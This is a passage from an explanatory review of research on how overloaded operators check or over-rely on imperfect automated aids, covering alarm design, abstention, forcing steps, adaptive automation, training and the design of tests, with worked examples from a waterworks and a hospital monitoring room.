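In Schuler's experiment, 125 students steered with a joystick and looked for threats in drone images, but could see only one task at a time. An aid indicated whether there was a threat. The share of its alarms that were true ranged from 18% to 67% across five groups. A right answer about a threat earned up to 5 points, but people who switched to the images lost an average of 3.97 points on steering. Schuler calculates that checking alarms was not worth the lost points in any group. Where 57% of alarms were true, following every alarm would earn an average of 2.85 points, compared with 2.15 for ignoring every alarm and 1.03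 for checking.

The students checked less as the session went on, but in the last quarter they still checked between 40% and 65% of alarms, depending on the group. By this standard they under-relied, because they would have scored higher by following or ignoring every alarm. The estimated loss of 3.97 points from checking may be too high, since it compares trials in which people chose to check with trials in which they did not, and poor steerers may have checked more often. But in the 57% group, checking would be the best policy only if the true loss were below 2.15 points, little more than half the estimate.

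Schuler also combined earlier experiments in which people did two tasks at once. As the share of true alarms rose, people followed more alarms without checking and checked fewer. The two trends crossed when about 70% of alarms were true. Schuler takes the match with Wickens and Dixon's figure as a sign that people check appropriately. But the right amount of checking depends on how much time and attention a check takes, so matching a single percentage cannot show that people checked the right amount. The trend for checking also came from only three publications.

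Vasconcelos and colleagues use a cost-benefit model to argue that people weigh the effort of solving a problem or checking the AI's answer against the reward for being right, and accept the answer when the effort does not seem worthwhile. In their experiments, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more of its wrong answers on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance only when the mazes were largest and tracing a route unaided took the most effort. A written list of steps ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and led to more over-reliance than the highlighted path.

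In another of these experiments, 114 people worked on the largest mazes and earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents. If checking always leads to the right exit, a check earns an average of 0.2 × 1 cent, or 0.2 cents, with the low bonus and 10 cents with the high one. At the researchers' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 0.2 cents buys less than a second of work and 10 cents buys 30 seconds. Someone who accepted the AI's answers for a 1-cent bonus may have over-relied on it by the researchers' measure and still used their time sensibly.

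The result fits half of the explanation for the conflicting experiments on stakes, since people became more careful when the aided task alone was worth more. The experiment had no second task to neglect, so it cannot test the other half. The result is also consistent with Haduong and Smith's finding that threatening to take people's money did not improve their use of advice. A maze contains all the evidence needed to catch a wrong answer, but a hotel review contains very little, and when d is close to zero, a check is worth almost nothing even if the stakes are high.

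The model by Vasconcelos and colleagues predicts what people will do, whereas the checking rule prescribes what they should do. The two also measure the burden of a check differently. In the maze experiments, it was the participant's own effort, while k in the rule is the harm to neglected tasks. These can conflict at work. A tired radiologist may find it easiest to accept the software's verdict on a scan, but that may be the wrong choice for her patient, who bears most of the harm if she skips a second look.

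### Where the rule can fail

The technician can apply the rule only if he has a good idea of r, and operators rarely do. According to Zhang and colleagues, people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. They describe an experiment in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was always 75% reliable. People who heard 60%, or even the correct figure of 75%, underestimated its reliability, while those who heard 90% came closer to the truth.

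A small error in judging a good aid's accuracy can reverse the decision. If the technician thinks his aid is right 99% of the time instead of 95%, he will value a check at $8 instead of $40 and skip it on a quiet night, when it costs $20. If he thinks the aid is right 90% of the time, he will value a check at $80 and make it during the burst, when it costs $60. He will be slow to correct such errors through experience, because he would need to verify roughly two hundred recommendations to tell a 95% aid from a 90% one with reasonable confidence. Each check also teaches him something about the aid, which the rule doesn't count, so an occasional check may be worthwhile even when he would accept the recommendation under the rule.

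The rule also assumes that checking never leads the technician to reject good advice. Participants in the hostile ship task rejected about nine correct recommendations in every hundred trials. Suppose the technician's checks lead him to reject only 2% of correct recommendations, at a loss of $1,000 each. That costs him 0.95 × 0.02 × 1,000, or $19 per check, which reduces the net benefit of checking on a quiet night from $40 to $21.

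Weighing delays against errors also requires a common unit. The technician can put a price on pumps and delays, but a hospital cannot easily say how many minutes of delay for other patients would be as bad as one wrong diagnosis. An average may also be a poor guide when a single error could be catastrophic, so an airline might reasonably require a check that costs more, on average, than it saves.

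The most serious difficulty is that r may fall when load rises. A burst main makes many readings abnormal at once, and an aid tuned on ordinary days may do badly with them. This would not show in its overall record. If one case in ten is unusual, an aid that is right in 80% of unusual cases and 97% of ordinary ones is still right about 95% of the time. During the burst, the technician should use r = 0.80. The benefit of a check is then 0.20 × 0.8 × 1,000, or $160, so he should check even though each second costs him $6. How often real aids fail this way is a separate question, but where they do, people should keep checking at the busiest moments.

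Load may also lower d, because a distracted person can open the right reading and miss what is wrong with it. If the aid is right in 80% of cases during the burst, a check has to reveal at least 30% of the aid's errors to be worth $60. Below 30%, the technician does better to accept every recommendation, at an average loss of $200 each. To make checking worthwhile, he needs more time or a reading that shows the error at a glance, since checking harder would not be enough.

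## Designing aids for overloaded operators

Designers can make an aid easier to check, or give its user more time to check it, by changing what the aid displays, what the user has to do and which jobs the aid takes over. Experiments support several of these changes, but few experiments compared busy people with unhurried ones. A change that helps a volunteer with one task may take more time than an overloaded operator has.

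### Evidence beside the advice

The most direct way to make an aid's advice easier to check is to put the evidence next to the recommendation, so that operators don't have to search for it. Researchers call an aid transparent if it shows how it arrived at its advice.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose which of two crewless vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and hazards such as storms changed these figures. An aid calculated the adjusted figures and recommended a vehicle. It was 65% reliable for some people and 90% reliable for others.

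All participants saw the adjusted figures as bars, and half also saw which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If a storm added 14 minutes to a journey but the aid had added only 10, this half could compare the two numbers directly. The others had to work out the sum themselves to find the mistake.

People with the fuller display averaged 13.5 seconds on correct decisions, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others. They also reported a lower workload (53.0 against 57.6 out of 100), and their stated trust was about the same. A similar saving could make a check worthwhile for a busy operator. Under the checking rule, cutting 4.5 seconds from the waterworks technician's ten-second check would reduce its cost during the burst from $60 to $33, below its $40 benefit.

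But the fuller display did not help people catch the aid's mistakes. People using the 90% aid rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% without it. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with a reliable aid did not study the extra detail closely. The study did not record where people looked, so some may have studied the detail and failed to understand it.

The researchers also conclude that the fuller display stopped people from rejecting good advice from the less reliable aid. Their score does not quite show this, because it counted a success only when a participant both accepted a correct recommendation and judged correctly whether the aid's figures were accurate. The success rate was 94% with the fuller display and 88% without it, but some of that difference may come from people who would have accepted the advice anyway and were better at judging the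 figures.

Participants had up to a minute for each mission and no second task, so the experiment does not show whether the fuller display would still save time under a heavy workload. The display's format probably matters. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions to its symbols and bars, whereas most earlier displays of this kind used text. In the maze experiments, too, a highlighted path worked better than written steps.

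Another approach is to show people the situation before any advice. In Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh's *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants decided whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Some first saw the positions of satellites and dust storms and the angle at which the craft would enter the atmosphere. Others went straight to six charts of the proposed flight path. Everyone gave a verdict, saw the AI's verdict and then made a final decision.

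In the second of two experiments, with 90 participants, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in one kind of weather. People who had seen the background information agreed with its wrong advice less often (p = 0.0006), but still did so around 40% of the time. They also reported more effort and mental demand, and they had no time limit.

Srivastava and colleagues present this as evidence for showing information in a particular order, but no group saw the same information after the advice. The content alone may explain the result, since people who never saw the weather could not notice that the AI failed in it. Designers can still learn from the experiment to display the conditions in which the aid is known to fail.

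### Alarms that show how sure the aid is

The designer of an alarm has to choose how strong a sign of trouble must be before the alarm goes off. A low threshold catches nearly every fault but produces many false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the alerts may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft.

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has two thresholds. Strong signs of trouble turn on a red light and weaker signs turn on an amber one. The number of alerts stays the same, but the operator can see which ones are more likely to be false and spend her time on those.

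Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared the two kinds of alarm in a version of their chemical plant task. Sixty people ordered chemicals while a monitor tested a container of the finished product every eight seconds. For half of them, every suspicious container set off the same red alarm. The other half received 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings that were much less certain. Some people in each half could also open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

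| | Plain alarms | Graded: red | Graded: amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the container, when checking was impossible | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked the picture first, when checking was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |

By these figures, people who could check made about 63 checks per hundred containers with plain alarms and 54 with graded ones. Those with graded alarms checked less but made no more mistakes about the containers. When checking was impossible, people with graded alarms made fewer mistakes. Whether or not they could check, they also completed more chemical orders correctly (p = 0.011), so the graded alarms seem to have freed some attention for that task.

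People also reported more trust in the graded alarms. But when they could open the pictures, their trust in the graded alarms fell during the session, while trust in the plain alarms rose slightly. Wiczorek and Manzey point out that people with graded alarms checked mostly amber warnings, so they kept seeing the cases where the system was least likely to be right. A hospital that surveyed its staff after introducing graded alarms could find trust declining even though the staff were using the alarms well.

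Everyone in this experiment had two tasks, but the researchers did not vary how demanding those tasks were. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, who proposed graded alarms in 1988, had people track a target while monitoring four numbers. They reported that graded alarms could help people divide their attention better without necessarily demanding more of it. The benefit appeared only under high workload, which is encouraging, but their experiment had just four participants.

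Colcombe's dissertation on cockpit displays that warn of nearby aircraft reports a contrary result. Lowering the alert threshold, which produced more false alarms, made people worse at steering and at remembering things, and using three alert levels did not make up for it. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether a related experiment, which Wickens and Colcombe published in 2007, is a fair test, because its alerts showed how close an aircraft was rather than how likely a conflict was. Colcombe also found that audible alerts tended to draw people quickly to the alerted task at the expense of the other one. For an overloaded operator, it may therefore be better to reserve sound for red alarms and show amber ones silently.

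The main danger of a graded alarm is that operators learn to act on red alarms without checking them. This is sensible only if nearly all red alarms are correct, both over a whole year and during emergencies, so designers need to measure the accuracy of red alarms in both cases.

### Aids that sometimes give no advice

An aid can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. In principle, this removes the recommendations that most need checking, but it also leaves the operator to handle the hardest cases without help.

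Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to an AI aid that sometimes gives no advice. Each of the 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For about half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers compared how often the two groups switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

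| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer: people who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer: everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden, from 1 to 5: people who rated their skills highly | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden, from 1 to 5: everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Abstention therefore affected confident and less confident people differently (p = 0.016), although the small drop among less confident people could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues say the difference arises because confident people tire of repeatedly comparing their own view with someone else's and welcome a break. But their own estimates suggest this relief played a small part, since lower burden raised confident people's acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15.

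The comparison group may also have faced more disagreement from the AI, because in place of the two abstentions it recommended an equally good alternative to whatever the person had chosen. The researchers found no sign that this caused the result.

The experiment provides little evidence about safety, because the AI abstained at random and its advice was always sound. An aid that abstains when it is unsure will abstain in clusters. Suppose an aid at a waterworks abstains in 5% of cases on an ordinary day, but in half of them when a main has burst and the readings are abnormal. At 40 cases an hour, the technician would go from deciding two cases an hour without help to deciding 20, when other problems also needed attention. Participants in the experiment had no second task, so the results cannot show how people would cope.

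A designer can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what happens to the cases the aid abandons. An operator who sees "No advice available", the message used in the experiment, doesn't learn what to do next. A message such as "pressure sensor faulty, use the reading from pump 11" would give her a first step, and an aid could send some cases directly to a colleague.

### Making people think first

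A forcing step makes people think for themselves before they can accept advice. An aid might hide its recommendation until the operator has entered her own answer, or ask her to name a reason the recommendation could be wrong. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues brought forcing steps to prominence in research on AI advice. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), forcing steps in that experiment reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

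Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the kind of thinking people do before reviewing an AI's work affects overreliance. They asked 214 people to do writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a comparison group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Combining the two exercises seemed no better and possibly worse.

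Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. A company that asked its staff which of the two to use would probably pick the less effective one.

One objection to forcing steps is that they demand effort when an operator has the least to spare. Writing tasks cannot show whether this objection holds, but in the alien medicine puzzles some people had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, either with or without time pressure.

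Answering first cut the share of bad recommendations that people followed by five percentage points without the clock and by 15 points with it. It also added about three seconds per puzzle without the clock and about 14 seconds with it. At the speeds people worked with the clock, those who answered first would finish about 65 puzzles an hour instead of 88, and their average accuracy score would be only 0.02 higher.

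Whether that is a good exchange depends on what happens to the other 23 cases. The operator loses little if they can wait until the next morning, but patients in an emergency department may be harmed more by the delay than by a slightly less accurate decision. Forcing steps therefore suit decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as shutting down a reactor or switching off an alarm for the rest of the night.

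Asking operators what might be wrong with an aid's advice works only if they take the question seriously. An operator with ten alerts waiting can just type "none". If she does this often enough, the habit may persist on quiet days, when she has time to answer properly.

### Changing who does what

Unlike the measures so far, adaptive automation shifts tasks between the operator and the machine as conditions change, usually by having the machine do more when the operator is busy. The system may offer help and wait for the operator to accept, or it may take over without asking. An offer leaves the operator in control but gives her one more thing to read. Army aviators accepted more of these offers when they reported a higher workload, although the offers appeared only after their performance had declined.

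Any adaptive system needs a trigger. If the trigger is an operator's mistake, help arrives late. Signals from the body could give earlier warning, but they are not always a reliable guide to a person's mental state. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* explores the use of brain activity. A computer can easily count waiting tasks, but this measures task load, not how the operator is coping. The operator could also report her own workload, if she has time.

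*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when automation has taken over and then fails. In the experiment, 204 students managed simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods. For half of the students, the automation prevented collisions itself by sending one aircraft to a different height. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students had to decide whether to intervene. Both kinds of automation failed to deal with six of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to notice and resolve themselves.

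Students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took an average of 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to deal with conflicts the automation missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum distance the students had to keep between aircraft. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. Workload was lower with the automation that did more, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

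These results partly fit a pattern that Onnasch and colleagues found when they combined earlier studies. As a machine does more, workload falls and routine performance improves, but people do worse when the machine fails.

The students also rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who usually resolved 80% of these conflicts would then resolve about 70%. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect.

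This creates a dilemma for adaptive automation, because an overloaded operator benefits most from extra automation but is also least able to recover if it fails. A system that takes over tasks when she is busy reduces her workload but makes recovery from a failure slower, while one that gives tasks back to keep her alert adds work she may not be able to manage.

Griffiths and colleagues see their findings as a step towards systems that respond to an operator's state, but they are cautious about which measure such systems should use. In their previous experiment, workload did not predict how well people recovered from failures, and higher trust was associated with slower recovery, whereas in this one it was associated with better recovery. A hospital or airline would need more consistent results before using workload ratings to shift control between the operator and the system.

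When a mistake would be grave, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advise using only low to moderate automation for choosing and carrying out actions, because a person may have to take over from a failed system without knowing what has been happening. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) cites this advice, along with some evidence that people prefer less automation when workload is high and the task is complex. Most adaptive systems would give them more automation in those conditions.

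One option is to automate the tasks that compete with the high-stakes decision and leave the decision itself to the operator. If steering draws a pilot's eyes away from the engine gauges, as harder steering did in the task-priority experiment, an autopilot can steer while she works out whether an engine is failing. She stays familiar with the engine, and if the autopilot makes an error, she is likely to see its effect on the aircraft's course. In an office, this would mean redirecting phone calls before letting software approve payments. The operator still has to recover when the automation fails, but on a task where less is at stake.

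*Ch3 Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, offers some support for this approach. It requires designers to give users relevant and meaningful tasks at every level of automation, on the grounds that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively. An aviator who only presses "confirm" while the machine works has a task, but probably not the kind the standard intends.

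Changing the division of labour can also cause confusion. An operator who does not know whether the machine is handling a task may leave it undone or duplicate the machine's work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, recommends keeping designs consistent and clearly explaining to existing users any upgrade that departs from them. For adaptive automation, this would mean having a few fixed settings, clearly displaying which one is active, and making no gradual changes in the background.

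### Training with failures and training with threats

All the measures above affect how an operator spends her time during a shift. Training takes place beforehand, so it can change her habits without adding anything to her screen.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, studied 24 people who ran a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered rare failures of the aid during training later opened more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, so the experience reduced complacency. But participants overall still checked incompletely, and most of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked little.

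With so few participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the researchers did not compare quiet and busy conditions. People who learn to check when they have time may still stop when their workload rises. Trainers could therefore include some of the failures in busy practice sessions, so that operators learn to recognize a wrong diagnosis when they have only a few seconds to look at it.

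Failure training could also make people too suspicious. An aid that is 95% reliable would produce only two failures in 40 practice cases, which may be too few for trainees to learn from. A trainer who includes eight failures can show more kinds of error, but trainees may conclude that the aid is wrong one time in five. The trainer should therefore tell them how often the aid fails in real use and why the practice session contains more failures.

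Based on their threat experiment, Sato and colleagues proposed adding risk to training to raise trust rather than increase checking. Even if the threat did raise trust, the experiment does not show that the effect would last after training, because the volunteers gave their ratings while the threat still applied. For the proposal to work, a pilot who had trained under the threat of repeating a session would still need to have more trust in her warning system months later, when she no longer faced any threat.

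Raising trust is also a questionable aim. Suppose a hospital's doctors moderately trust two aids, one that is right 95% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. If training raises their trust in both by the same amount, they will make better use of the first and worse use of the second, and they will be no better at judging which is more reliable. They may need training that lowers their trust in the second aid.

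In the air traffic experiment, students dealt with more of the missed conflicts after their trust had risen above their own average. This may not support Sato and colleagues' proposal, because Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students learnt to predict what the automation would do. If so, the learning helped them and the higher trust rating only reflected it, so raising the rating by other means would not bring the same benefit.

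Feedback is a more promising way to adjust trust. In the crewless vehicle experiment, participants learnt after every mission whether the aid had been right. By the end, those with the 90% aid rated their trust at 3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for those with the 65% aid. The researchers had also described one aid as highly reliable and the other as only reasonably reliable, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

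Risk may still be useful in training if the aim is better checking. People repairing virtual masts opened more readings when they could fall 70 metres, although their trust did not change. A simulator could likewise give a missed error serious consequences, then show trainees which reading would have revealed it.

### A hospital monitoring room

Suppose a hospital employs a monitor watcher, who sits in a central room and follows the heart rhythms of 40 patients on several wards. An aid alerts her when it detects a possibly dangerous rhythm and recommends sending a nurse to the bedside. She also spends 30 minutes of every hour answering calls from the wards and registering new patients. The numbers are invented to show how the measures fit together.

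The aid produces 20 alerts an hour on a quiet shift and 90 on an overloaded one. All alerts look the same. To check one, the watcher has to find the patient's heart trace on another screen, which takes 30 seconds. Checking every alert takes 10 minutes an hour on the quiet shift but 45 on the overloaded one. Her other work brings the total on the overloaded shift to 75 minutes of work per hour, so she has to skip some checks or leave calls unanswered.

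The hospital should begin by showing the last few seconds of the trace beside each alert, with the suspicious heartbeats marked. If each check then takes 10 seconds, 90 checks would take 15 minutes, and the watcher would have 45 minutes of work in the hour. This change should save time, but based on the vehicle experiment, the hospital should not count on the watcher noticing more of the aid's errors.

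The next step is to grade the alerts. Suppose 10 of the 90 are red, of which nine are genuine, and 80 are amber, of which eight are genuine. For a red alert, the watcher sends a nurse immediately and looks at the trace while the nurse is on the way. This wastes about one trip an hour but gets help to nine patients 10 seconds sooner. If she did the same for amber alerts, nurses would make 72 wasted trips an hour, so she looks at those traces first.

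Some of the other measures should change with the workload:

| Part of the job | Quiet shift | Overloaded shift |
|---|---|---|
| Red alert | Send a nurse, then look at the trace | The same |
| Amber alert | Look at the trace, then decide | The same |
| Unreadable signal | The aid gives no advice and notifies the patient's nurse | The same |
| Practice at reading traces | For one amber alert in ten, the watcher enters her own reading before she sees the aid's | Suspended |
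| Switching off a patient's alerts | The watcher must first enter the rhythm she sees | The same |
| Calls and registrations | The watcher handles them | A colleague takes them when more than three alerts are waiting |
| Looking for rhythms the aid has missed | The watcher looks through all 40 traces every half hour | A colleague does this |

The instructions for alerts stay the same on both shifts, so the watcher does not have to remember a second set of rules when she is busiest. Unreadable signals usually come from a loose electrode. They go to the patient's nurse because the nurse has to refit the electrode anyway and the watcher could not judge the rhythm from a bad trace either.

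The practice readings are a forcing step that the watcher has time for only on the quiet shift, when they come up about twice an hour. The forcing step before switching off a patient's alerts applies on both shifts, because the watcher rarely switches alerts off and a mistake could leave the patient unprotected for hours.

When alerts pile up, the hospital relieves the watcher of phone calls and paperwork. It does not let the aid dismiss amber alerts by itself. That would save more of her checking time, but she would lose track of patients she might later have to rescue, and eight of the 80 amber alerts each hour are genuine. The number of waiting alerts triggers the relief, and the computer can count them without interrupting her. An experienced watcher may manage five waiting alerts comfortably while a new watcher struggles with two, so each also needs a button to ask for help earlier or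 take back the phone calls.

These measures don't help when the aid misses a dangerous rhythm and produces no alert. Checking 40 traces for missed rhythms takes three minutes and 20 seconds, at five seconds each, and usually finds nothing. A busy watcher is likely to drop this check first, so a colleague takes it over on the overloaded shift.

Before her first shift, the watcher practises on recordings that include false red alerts and dangerous rhythms that triggered no alert. Some of these errors occur during busy periods. After each case, she learns whether the aid was right and how she could have told from the trace.

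The plan depends on having a colleague to call. If nobody is free on an overloaded shift, new registrations should be delayed first, because late paperwork does less harm than a nurse reaching a patient late. If that is still not enough, the hospital has too few people to monitor 40 patients, and a better display will not make up for the shortage.

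## Testing aids under load and the rules that apply

The plan for the monitoring room relies on guesses about how the watcher will behave, and the hospital can check them only by testing her and the aid together. Suppose the hospital is considering a second aid that looks for signs of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in patients' results and recommends whether a nurse should call a doctor. The developer ran the aid on ten thousand old patient records, and it was right in 95% of them.

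That figure is r in the checking rule. It does not show how often nurses would check the aid, how many of its errors they would notice or how often they would overrule it when it was right. In the hostile ship task, the aid picked the right ship in 87% of trials, but the people using it were right in 75%.

If the developer next had nurses judge one patient at a time in a quiet room, the test would measure only how they check the aid when they have nothing else to do. It could miss complacency, which appeared in the 1993 experiment only when people also had to steer and manage fuel.

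### Crossing load with stakes

A better test has nurses judge simulated patients at two levels of load and two levels of stakes. Under low load, a nurse deals only with the aid's recommendations, while under high load she also answers calls and prepares medicines. When stakes are low, she receives a fixed fee, and when they are high, she loses part of a bonus for each wrong decision about sepsis. The four combinations can show whether load has a different effect when more is at stake. The hospital should also decide whether the bonus depends only on the sepsis decisions or also on the calls and medicines, because under the checking rule only a bonus for sepsis decisions alone clearly favours more checking.

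The nurses then have to rate their workload and the risk they feel, so the hospital can check that both manipulations worked. In Sato and colleagues' threat experiment, the risk manipulation worked but the workload manipulation did not. A short pilot with a few nurses would reveal such a failure in time to make the work harder.

The test should record both stated trust and behaviour, because the two can respond differently. Two of the six studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed show this. Klingbeil and colleagues found that trust ratings fell after the AI made errors, but reliance fell less. Fahnenstich and colleagues found that higher risk affected stated trust more than reliance, the opposite of what happened on the virtual masts. Few of the six studies measured what people did after the system's performance got worse. None used a formal calibration analysis, which would compare how often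 people expect the aid to be right with how often it is.

Responses to right and wrong advice need separate scores. Suppose nurses under low load accept 80% of the aid's right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones, and under high load they accept 90% and 60%. In a thousand cases, of which the aid gets 50 wrong, the results would be:

| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations rejected | 190 | 95 |
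| Wrong recommendations accepted | 15 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 795 | 875 |

The nurses make correct decisions more often when they are busy, but they also accept twice as many wrong recommendations. If most of those recommendations miss cases of sepsis, the hospital may prefer the nurses' slower and less accurate work when they are less busy.

### Too few errors

The test requires cases in which the aid gives wrong advice, but a good aid rarely does. If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases and each nurse judges 40 patients, she sees two errors. Thirty nurses see 60 errors in total, or 15 in each of the four conditions.

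If nurses accept six of the 15 wrong recommendations in one condition, their estimated acceptance rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 64%. If high load raises the true rate from 40% to 60%, the test would detect the increase only about a third of the time, even with the two levels of stakes combined to give 30 wrong recommendations at each level of load. The hospital would need about 95 nurses to detect it four times out of five.

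Testing whether the effect of load depends on stakes would require far more nurses. If load raised acceptance by 20 percentage points when stakes were low and not at all when they were high, a study would need about 380 nurses to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. These figures are rough because they treat each error as independent evidence, although one nurse's responses to two errors are probably similar.

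Planting more errors is the obvious remedy, but it makes the aid that nurses experience less accurate. The last row of the table uses the waterworks technician's figures, in which a check catches 80% of errors and each accepted error costs $1,000.

| | Aid wrong in 5% of cases | Aid wrong in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each nurse meets in 40 cases | 2 | 12 |
| Errors 30 nurses meet | 60 | 360 |
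| Errors in each condition | 15 | 90 |
| Average benefit of a check | $40 | $240 |

Checking the less reliable aid is worth six times as much as checking the more reliable one. Nurses who notice how often it fails should check it more, so they would probably catch a larger share of its errors than they would on the ward. Telling them that the aid is 95% reliable would not solve this for long, because they would soon notice that it fails more often than that.

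The hospital could instead keep the error rate at 5% and run a longer test. If 30 nurses handled 200 patients each, they would encounter 300 errors in total, or 75 per condition. At 30 seconds per patient, the test would take each nurse an hour and 40 minutes, which the hospital could spread over several days.

A study could also use checking as its main outcome. In every case, even when the aid is right, researchers can record whether the nurse opened the patient's results before responding, so 30 nurses with 40 patients each provide 1,200 observations, or 300 in each of four conditions. This is the most efficient way to learn whether load reduces checking. The study still needs some cases in which the aid is wrong, because a hurried nurse may open the right result and miss the problem in it.

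Another option is to give every nurse a long run of correct advice and then the same wrong recommendation. This yields only one response per nurse, but it tests nurses when a habit of not checking is most dangerous.

Whichever method the hospital chooses, the errors should resemble those the aid really makes. If the developer reverses some correct recommendations, many of the mistakes will be obvious. A working aid is more likely to be wrong about patients who would puzzle a nurse too.

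### Experts, practice and fading fear

Experts are hard to recruit. The Army study had 17 aviators, who would encounter 34 errors in total if each encountered two. Students are easier to find, but they may respond differently from experts. Special operations soldiers felt less risk and workload than students did in the same convoy task, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. A hospital could reasonably use students to choose between two displays, then test the better one with its own nurses.

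Even experienced nurses are beginners with a new aid. On the first day, some of their workload comes from learning where the buttons are, and they have little experience on which to base their trust. In the experiment by Sato, Chancey and Yamani, people's trust rose over three sessions and they looked at the gauges less. Nurses should therefore practise until their performance levels off, and some should return for a second test several weeks later.

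The effect of high stakes may also wear off. Participants on the virtual masts became less afraid of the drop within one session, so a single test could overstate how carefully people check when stakes are high. The hospital could have nurses rate the risk at every session. If their ratings and their checking both fell, the hospital would have some reason to expect less checking on the ward than in the first test.

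### A simulated chemical plant

Questionnaires interrupt people, and logs of their actions do not show how hard they found the task. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, combined both with physiological measurements. Students ran a simulated formaldehyde plant in three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In each scenario, something failed, such as the automatic control of pressure in a tank, and the students had to bring the plant back to normal by hand. In the third, a second critical alarm led to a flood of alarms.

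One group had on-screen procedures for each alarm. The other also had an AI system that named the likely cause of the problem, selected the steps to follow and suggested exact control settings. The simulator logged alarms and participants' actions, glasses tracked their eyes, and a smartwatch measured their pulse, temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Participants also answered questions about their workload, awareness of the situation and, if they had the AI, trust in it.

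The group with the AI reacted and recovered faster and reported a lower workload, but its members were less aware of the situation, which suggests a trade-off. A test that measured only speed and workload would have missed the difference in awareness.

The physiological results are harder to interpret because people with the AI had a lower pulse, which may indicate less stress, but higher skin conductance, which may indicate more. Abbas and colleagues mention only the pulse in their conclusion. Within the AI group, people who trusted the system more reacted faster and had a lower pulse. But the researchers compared dozens of measures and reported correlations above 0.4. In a group of 25, a correlation that strong arises by chance about one time in twenty, so some of those they reported are probably accidental.

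They also contradict themselves. In the abstract and conclusion, they write that the AI increased situational awareness, but in the results and discussion, that awareness was lower with it. In the results, they rate overall performance higher without the AI, but in the discussion they rate it higher with the AI. They report 47 participants, but their two groups, of 23 and 25, add up to 48. They give no significance tests for the differences between the groups.

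The study has a more basic gap as a test of reliance, because it included no wrong advice. The researchers treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as human error. A participant who sensibly overruled a bad suggestion would have received the same score as one who turned the wrong control. The researchers also averaged each person's results across the three scenarios, which hid any difference between facing a few alarms and facing a flood of them.

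Abbas and colleagues fitted a statistical model to logs of the plant, its alarms and participants' actions, and report that it predicted failure in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy. They do not mention testing the model on new participants, for whom it might be much less accurate. If it held up, a plant could use data it already records to spot operators in difficulty after an aid goes into service, without requiring them to wear a watch.

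### What logs can add

Logs can capture many errors even when errors are rare. If 30 nurses each receive 40 recommendations per shift and 5% are wrong, the logs will contain 60 errors after each nurse has worked one shift and 6,000 after each has worked a hundred. The logs also cover nurses who are experienced with the aid and are treating real patients.

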